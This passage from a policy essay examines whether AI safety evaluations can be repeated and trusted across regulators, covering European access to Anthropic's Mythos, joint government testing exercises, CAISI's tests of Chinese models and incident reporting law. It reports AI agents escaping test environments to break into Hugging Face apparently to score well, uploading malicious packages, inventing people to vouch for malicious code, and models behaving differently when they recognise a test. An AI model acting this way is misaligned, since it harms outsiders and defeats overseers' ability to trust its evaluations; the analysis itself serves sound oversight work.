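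European authorities had no such access. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Those talks had given the agency some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment.

The AI Act didn't help much at first. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put Mythos on the market. Whether it was on the market was debatable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model can count as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. The companies testing Mythos might have met that condition if they used it to secure software they sold in Europe. But even if the Act applied, the AI Office couldn't enforce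 it until August.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the committee that its talks with Anthropic hadn't yielded access either, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure to get access if it needed to once the enforcement powers began.

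Anthropic agreed in principle in June to let ENISA test the model. The Commission confirmed in September, five months after the announcement, that ENISA was testing it. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers led Anthropic to grant access.

ENISA's tests may not answer the questions Europeans had in April. The Next Web reports that the agency received Mythos 5, while AISI had tested Mythos Preview. If these are different versions, ENISA's results can't confirm AISI's. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were switched on, and a model that refuses to write an attack in one configuration may write it in another.

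### What Europe took on trust

For those five months, European officials had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of the model and AISI's published assessment. Sioli said in May that the AI Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities", but without access to the model, the office must have relied on other people's evidence. The British assessment was valuable because AISI didn't sell the model. But it didn't establish whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems, which a government protecting banks and power grids would especially want to know.

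Officials also had to trust Anthropic's account of how the model behaved and its judgement about who should have it, without knowing who all the recipients were. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic published an assessment of how four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. An outside agency that later tests a model won't necessarily discover such an incident, so it still relies on what the developer reports.

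The wait may not have done much harm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the parliamentary committee that companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. But Europe was relying on an outsider's judgement that the danger was manageable, and could not check it.

The Decoder blames Europe's lack of a technical counterpart to Britain's AISI, which has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) had already noted in March 2025 that AISI had tested 16 models and the EU's AI Office none. It suggested that the two could share evaluation methods, or even recognise each other's results.

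Staffing can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its cyber models in May, when the AI Office was no better staffed than in April. AISI has no legal power to demand a model either, and tests what companies choose to submit. So in spring 2026, developers largely decided who got to test their models. Since August the AI Office has had the power to demand access, but it has not yet shown how quickly it can use that power.

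### Countries with few testing rules of their own

Most governments have neither the EU's powers nor AISI's access. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of 20 jurisdictions that don't host a developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They looked for provisions directing someone to test an AI model or system, or to check claims about one, and found 136 in 16 jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026.

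Only six of these are in binding law, and only two of the six apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Under Article 30, companies should try to have "high-impact" AI certified in advance. That is a weak duty, which may be why the survey's abstract says that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, while 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Singapore publishes detailed testing methods, but using them is voluntary. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

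These counts cover what the documents require, not what happens in practice. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order, so a voluntary rule may have more effect there than elsewhere. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete.

The survey shows that most of these governments rely on foreign evaluations without having decided to. A Swiss or Peruvian official who wants to know whether a new American model is dangerous can read what the developer published under California's law, or AISI's report if there is one. Neither country requires anyone to test the model again. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require some testing, but none has passed. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they didn't expect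 it to advance in its present form.

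## Can AI evaluations be repeated and checked by another regulator?

To check a report that a new American model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises, a Swiss official would need the same model version, exercises, surrounding software, computing budget and grading method. If any of these differs, the score may differ even though nobody has made a mistake.

### What has to match

A developer that offers its model over the internet can change it without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The version tested in March may no longer be available in May. Downloading the model's weights solves this problem because the file stays the same.

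People often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which can make it slightly worse. CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its testers reproduced two of the company's published scores, so the rounding probably did little harm.

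Developers also add filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI tested American models with these filters switched off to measure the most they could do. A foreign regulator with only the public version might record a lower score for the same model.

The software around a model gives it the exercise, lets it run commands and sets the format of its answer. For three maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it, although the prompt contains no help with the maths.

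The computing budget covers how much text the model may produce and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving an exercise each time it tries. A tester who reports the average attempt will give it 20 percent. One who allows ten attempts and counts any success will find that it solves the exercise with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

A developer worried about a dangerous ability should usually report how often the model succeeds at least once in ten tries, since a criminal can also try ten times. But if another developer reports the success rate for single tries, a regulator who compares the first developer's 89 percent with the second's 20 percent may be comparing two identical models.

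Grading is simple when an exercise has one right answer. It is much harder when somebody has to decide whether a model behaved safely.

### When governments ran the same tests

Government institutes from several countries have tested models together three times to find out how much these choices matter. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same school maths problems to Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They used similar methods, giving the model eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

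The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the differences came from how each team's software picked out the final answer and how much the model could write. No team could have found these causes from the others' scores alone. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4.

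The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a reading test. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's, and 82.7 with America's more detailed ones. All three scores are legitimate, but the American score better reflects what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. So a regulator who gets 73 can't accuse a developer who reported 83 of lying unless the developer misdescribed its method.

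The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, which the network published that July, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third such exercise. In one half of the exercise, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, and others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. Depending on the language, one agent behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 percent of the tasks and the other in 14 to 35 percent.

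Some of that variation could be chance, because each agent did each task only once. The better agent passed 57.1 percent of the tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent, that 9.7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

A better score in another language can also mislead. Both agents behaved more safely in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even if somebody had planted a malicious instruction. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results thought the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator in Tehran who saw only the pass rate might think the safeguards worked.

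The testers also compared human graders with two AI graders. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, an AI grader sometimes passed an agent that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, because the agent hadn't finished the task, while people failed it for starting. Developers often use AI graders because people are slow and expensive, so a regulator who repeats an AI-graded safety test with human graders should expect a worse result.

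In the other half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks, giving each model ten attempts at each. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit, which caps how much text a model can process, hardly helped. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect either. Making the models' answers more random worsened the results of one of the two models.

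This is more encouraging than the first exercise, but a regulator can't tell from it which settings can safely differ in the next test. The models were also too weak to make much use of a larger token budget. One ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder exercises, mostly because it kept repeating itself. A stronger model might use the extra tokens to solve the exercise.

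Faults in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one exercise were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was really named encrypt.py, and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. On the easier set of exercises, a keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files and broken connections in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. The faults may not have caused all those failures, and a regulator would have to read the transcripts to find out which ones they did cause. Two regulators who use the same faulty exercises can get the same score even though it is too low.

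### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek's own data suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) tested it in April 2026, the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two sides don't seem to disagree much about scores on the same test. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The disagreement is mainly about which tests to count. These are CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's data put level with it:

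| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |

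CAISI combined the results of all its tests and estimated that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance.

One explanation is that V4 Pro had seen public questions, or very similar ones, during training. But it also lagged on the public hacking test, so that can't be the only reason. The science and maths questions may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

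CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, and DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench without the questions. Another country's institute could make the result much more convincing by running PortBench on both models.

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI probably added more by testing hacking and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results. It found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved attacking software.

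CAISI and Britain's AISI then jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 they reported that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

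Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the institutes to some of their tests. In one test, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI planned to test the model in the same way as other open-weight models once it could download the weights.

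The same assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives GLM-5.2 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 21.4 percent two weeks earlier. If the two scores were about equally precise, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20. Something in the set-up may therefore have changed, but the institutes don't explain the difference. The gap doesn't affect the finding that Kimi K3 did better, but it would matter if a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 22 percent, because GLM-5.2 would be covered under the later score and exempt under the earlier one.

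Other testers have found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. The testing company Vals reported that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the company's hacking tasks on simulated networks, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's most advanced model for such work, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals used different tasks and later models, so its results don't contradict CAISI's. But an official who read only Vals's evaluation would think the Chinese models were much less far behind than an official who read only CAISI's.

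### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026. The company said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The model solved 81 percent of the problems in a hacking test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the restricted model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

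Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it released the weights. This slightly overstated the problem, because outsiders could already send the model questions through Moonshot's paid service, though they couldn't be sure that the company would keep serving the same version. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with enough computing power can now test a fixed copy.

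Outsiders still can't check the claim about hacking. Moonshot's results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, list xdev-bench-hard as an internal test, so the company would have to share the problems. Moonshot also released only the restricted model. Without the other version, nobody else can confirm the 90.5 percent figure or tell whether removing the material made any difference.

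The test also seems to be very small. The scores Moonshot published for Kimi K3.1 Pro and two rival models, 81.0, 85.7 and 57.1 percent, match 17, 18 and 12 correct answers out of 21, and the 90.5 percent matches 19. If the test has 21 problems, the reported cut in hacking ability is a difference of two problems, which could easily be luck. Removing the material may have worked, but this result is weak evidence that it did.

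Outsiders can learn more from ExploitBench, because its problems are public. Moonshot reported 74.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, more than twice what the British and American institutes had measured for Kimi K3. Part of that increase could come from a different set-up. An institute with both sets of weights could check this by running both models with the same set-up.

The regulator should also try to train the hacking ability back in, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. CAISI similarly notes that users can strip safeguards out of an open-weight model. A score for the published weights is therefore a minimum estimate of what a determined criminal could get from them.

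Repeating these evaluations costs money. The model's full weights occupy about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily rounded version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. A small country's regulator would have to rent a large server or rely on somebody who has one.

Alibaba took the opposite approach in November, when it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Outsiders can test such a model only through the company's service, so they can't keep a fixed copy. They also have to send their questions to Alibaba, which could use them to train the next version. A dishonest developer could recognise a regulator's account and give it a safer model than other customers get.

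A developer can solve these problems without publishing its weights. Alibaba could give a regulator private access to a fixed version and promise in writing not to record the questions. That would be nearly as good as a download for checking, without making the model available to hackers. But the regulator would need Alibaba's cooperation or legal power to demand access, as Europeans found when they wanted to test Claude Mythos.

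### Models that recognise a test

A regulator can repeat an evaluation exactly and still be misled, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises nine test questions out of ten, its score will be

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80 = 97.1 percent.

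A second regulator who uses the same questions will also get a refusal rate of about 97 percent. Their agreement would look reassuring even though real users would get a refusal only 80 percent of the time.

A test can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. In the third joint exercise, testers asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so and added a note that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the application had appeared real.

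In English, the testers noticed at least two cases like this for one agent and five for the other. These are few among 156 tasks, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Seah and colleagues attribute many of the cases to unrealistic tools and recommend making them more realistic. A second regulator can help by writing its own tasks instead of repeating the first regulator's, and by comparing the results with how the model treats real users. If a model does much better on the tests than in real use, the regulator should distrust its test scores.

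### Secrecy and the law

Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could help someone make one, and developers could train their models on leaked questions. CAISI therefore keeps its biology questions private, along with its tests of whether outsiders can hijack an agent. But a foreign regulator who can't see the questions can't tell whether they were too easy or the grading too generous.

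Institutes that trust each other can share secret tests, as the British and American ones partly did with Kimi K3. Otherwise, a test's owner could let a few foreign officials read it on site under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for showing developers' secrets to outside auditors. It notes that developers now usually grant such access through private contracts and can influence what the outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish.

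Data transfer laws can limit a foreign regulator's access to records of real conversations, which it would need to find out whether a model behaves as well with users as it does in tests. EU law limits sending personal data to countries outside the EU. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without the government's approval. These laws rarely prevent anyone from repeating a test, because most test questions contain no real person's data.

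Criminal law can forbid some tests. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, including one made with AI, so a company couldn't test whether its image generator would produce such images without risking prosecution. In November 2025 the British government announced a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under strict conditions.

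This is a sensible change, because otherwise criminals are likely to be the first to find a weakness. But permission from a British minister doesn't protect a tester in another country. A foreign regulator whose own law has no such exception would have to accept the British result or arrange for an authorised tester in Britain to repeat the test.

Hacking tests raise a milder version of the problem, because a researcher who tries to make a model write an attack may break the developer's terms of use and lose access, or even be sued. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect people who do such research in good faith, provided they follow established practices.

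Chinese experts also want evaluations that other countries can check. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call on countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. They assessed 24 countries and found most weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. The joint exercises come closest to what they propose, but the named participants in the third exercise included no institute from China or the United States, where companies build most of the leading models.

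## Does the reasoning about drug trials apply to AI evaluations?

Foreign AI evaluations are easier to check than foreign drug trials because a regulator with access to the model can often rerun the evaluation, while a trial can't be repeated on the same patients as if they had never taken the drug. But other differences make foreign AI evaluations harder to trust.

| | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
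|---|---|---|
| Can another regulator repeat it? | Rarely, and at great cost | Often within weeks, with access to the model |
| Who runs it? | Usually hospital doctors, whom the company pays | Usually the company's own staff |
| Is there an agreed standard of conduct? | Yes, GCP | No |
| How long does the result hold? | Usually years, because the drug stays the same | Until the developer changes the model, its filters or its tools |
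| Whom can it hurt? | Participants | Usually nobody, occasionally outsiders |
| What differs between countries? | Patients and medical care | Languages, users and tools |

### Rerunning the model

The argument for accepting any data that a regulator can verify is much stronger when the regulator has the model. FDA inspectors have to judge from old records whether a trial happened as the company described it, but a regulator with a copy of a model can produce new data. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the regulator repeats 200 of them, chosen at random. If the model really refuses only 90 percent, it will comply about 20 times instead of about four. That difference is too large to be chance, so the regulator can detect the discrepancy without knowing whether anyone supervised the original test.

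Omissions also matter less in AI evaluations than in drug trials. A drug regulator can't inspect a trial that nobody has disclosed, but an AI regulator who suspects that a developer left out a test with unfavorable results can run a similar one.

Without access to the model, the regulator is worse off than the FDA. A hospital's charts come from people outside the drug company, whereas an AI developer usually controls the model, the logs and the test questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. As *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses, the developer may also know how its model behaves when the model doesn't recognise a test, while regulators see only the test results. Even when a model does recognise a test, training can stop its output from mentioning this, which removes a clue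 an outside auditor might have used.

### What speed is worth

People who favour lighter regimes argue that patients suffer while they wait for a drug. Delay seems to matter even more for AI, because models go out of date quickly. A 30-day review would take up a sixth of the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months, but less than half a percent of the life of a drug that sells for 20 years.

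However, people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so a month's delay means only a month without the improvement, while a patient with an untreatable disease has no existing treatment to use in the meantime. Delaying a model does the most harm when the model can do something urgent, such as finding software flaws before criminals do.

Speed also matters for safety because the EU, California and New York don't make developers wait for a regulator's approval before they release a model. If an evaluation is slow, millions of people may be using the model before officials have the results. Results from a rough foreign test within a week can be more useful than results from a thorough domestic test that finishes after the next model is released.

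This is a good reason to accept quick tests, but not much of a reason to prefer weak oversight. AISI could assess Claude Mythos Preview months before European agencies because it had skilled staff and access to the model.

### Equivalent to what?

A regulator that wants to accept evidence only from places with equivalent oversight needs a standard for judging equivalence. Drug regulators have GCP, but AI regulators have no similar standard. Lee and colleagues note that testers don't use standard methods, which makes their evidence hard to verify or reproduce. They also note that countries emphasise different things, such as dangerous capabilities or human oversight.

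Governments don't ask for the same tests. In their survey of 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only two documents, one from the EU and one from Britain, that mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Only Australian and Indian documents mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. An EU official judging whether India's oversight was equivalent would mostly be comparing lists of different tests.

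The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives countries credit if their national accreditation body has signed an international mutual recognition arrangement. Signing suggests that a country can check whether its laboratories follow a written procedure, but this doesn't help much with AI evaluations until someone writes a procedure for them.

A standard for AI evaluations could work like Good Clinical Practice (GCP), which sets out how to run a drug trial and what to record. It could require testers to keep the transcripts and record everything that somebody else would need to repeat the evaluation, all of which they could do now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that AISI has said evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The standard needn't wait for that, because GCP doesn't certify that drugs are safe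 either.

### Tests without participants

The ethical case for refusing evidence is weaker for AI evaluations such as maths tests, which have no human participants to coerce. But some evaluations involve people. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of a randomised trial to test whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Volunteers in such a trial would need the same protection as patients in a drug trial, and a regulator could refuse the results if they didn't get it.

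The other argument for refusing such evidence was that some governments suppress bad news. That is a weak reason to reject tests of an open-weight model, since a European regulator can repeat them without the Chinese government's approval. It is a stronger reason when the regulator needs to know about something that can't be repeated, such as an accident during testing.

### Languages, users and tools

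A drug may act differently in different bodies, but the same model weights work the same way in every country. The languages people use, the requests they make and the tools they connect to the model do change from place to place. The joint exercises found that an agent's safety can vary a good deal between languages. The EU has 24 official languages, and a developer that has tested its safeguards only in English hasn't shown that they work in the others, such as Hungarian.

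Regulators can therefore reasonably ask for local evidence, which costs much less to produce for AI systems than for drugs. A drug company has to recruit new patients for a bridging study, while an AI developer needs translators, people who speak the language to check the grading, and some computing time.

A test can also fail to apply because the tested set-up differs from the product. Tests with the developer's filters switched off help to predict what a skilled attacker might achieve, but they don't show how often the public version would refuse. A regulator needs results from tests with the filters on as well as off.

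### The developer as tester

An AI developer often builds the model, writes the test, runs it and grades the answers itself, whereas a drug company depends on hospital doctors to run its trial.

A developer can get a misleading result without falsifying anything if it stops trying once the model has failed to do something dangerous. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. However, failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed, and a company that wants to sell the model has a reason not to try hard.

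Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want its findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Suppose a developer updates its model or filters every month, and one update in ten changes an important safety result. After six updates, the chance that at least one has done so is

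1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47.

A regulator that relies on a foreign test therefore needs to know about changes made after the test, but the foreign tester may not know about them either.

### When tests hurt outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them score well. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta reported a similar case and blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CTV News.

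Government testers at AISI also had an accident, after deliberately giving agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer could have been fooled, but refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

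Patients in a trial are supposed to know the risks and agree to them. The people whom these agents targeted hadn't agreed to anything, and neither had the pedestrians near Uber's test cars in Arizona. Uber's records were good, but a model that breaks out of a test can also ruin the evidence, because a score it got by finding the answers doesn't measure its ability to solve the problems.

### Whose oversight covered the break-ins?

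Several countries could have claimed the right to oversee a single test. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) describes Irregular as an Israeli startup and links it to both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. An Israeli company could therefore have been testing an American model when the model broke into a system in a third country.

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in may not have been one. Three of the law's four categories require injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Even when an incident qualifies, California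 requires little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a short description, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

EU law may cover more, but it's unclear how much. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property, apparently meaning physical property. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's exemption for models that aren't yet on the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it would judge each incident separately.

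OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI thinks the clearest reason for EU law to apply is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The EU's power to demand a report on a dangerous test may therefore have depended on when OpenAI released a different model.

In practice, the Commission relied partly on companies' goodwill to learn about incidents. Both companies told it about theirs before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. But OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that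 the AI Office has since asked leading developers whether they test their models in environments that the models can't escape.

None of these laws seems to have required an independent body to approve the tests in advance, as an ethics committee approves a trial. The closest equivalent to GCP came from a company, Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules Anthropic now wants outside organisations to follow when they test unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Testers should normally block internet access, check the environment before each evaluation, make sure the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits and watch it in real time. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests until these rules were in place, so poor safety delayed the testers' work.

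Anthropic can apply its rules in any country because testers need its permission to use its models. But it can relax those rules, and a competitor may require less of testers.

When a test has harmed outsiders, a European regulator would do better to copy the EPA's rule on unethical pesticide studies than to refuse the results entirely. The regulator would give the developer no credit for reassuring results but would still use any evidence of danger. If the harm was a break-in, the break-in is often the most important evidence.

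### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check developers' safety claims, with deep access to confidential information. They argue that publishing everything would expose legitimate secrets, that companies shouldn't assess themselves, and that governments may lack the expertise to do all the checking. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, because an evaluation of a finished product would miss an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

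They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. A foreign regulator could use the levels to see how far an audit depended on the developer's word.

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, finding other ways to pay auditors, and creating a body to supervise them, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. These measures would help, but Europeans would then have to decide whether to trust an American supervisor. The supervisor would also need access abroad. The PCAOB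 couldn't fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China until 2022, after the United States passed a law that could have stopped trading in their clients' shares.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, shows how much access an auditor can already get. Anthropic says METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides extend it. These terms are generous, but a regulator shouldn't depend on a developer's willingness to offer them. METR acknowledges that a full investigation can take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so audits this deep will suit serious incidents better than routine updates.

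### Recognising each other's tests

Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that AISI and the EU's AI Office could recognise each other's results. This would save developers from repeating tests and make better use of the few skilled testers. The two bodies could follow the OECD's system for laboratory data, in which countries accept each other's data but draw their own conclusions.

A binding duty to accept results would be risky, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result everywhere. Sharing results without such a duty is safer. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a registry in which institutes would record which safety claims they had audited and with what restrictions. A Polish official might learn from it that AISI had tested a model's hacking ability but nobody had tested its safeguards in Polish. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article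 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

Recognition also requires continuing trust in the other institute. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its measurements may still be excellent, but reviewing an institute every ten years, the interval in the OECD's system, would be far too slow to catch this kind of mistake.

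### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Belfield (2024) develops a similar idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would monitor national rules for the most advanced AI, and countries without a certified system couldn't import the best AI chips.

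Belfield thinks this could work because training a leading model takes huge, visible data centres, and many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. Governments would have a strong reason to join, and cheating would be hard to hide. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that the case for them would be much weaker if developers could train advanced models with far less computing power or across many sites.

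A regulator would also learn little about a particular test from a certificate. European aviation officials had good reasons to trust the American system and still didn't know what Boeing had done to the 737 MAX. And if a Californian developer hired an Israeli tester, a certificate for the United States might not cover the test. There is a political problem too, since an agency could hardly threaten to cut off chips to the United States, where many of the leading developers are. Certification might help spread minimum rules, but it's a poor substitute for checking evaluations.

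### Three files in Brussels

Suppose three developers outside the EU each tell the AI Office that their new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

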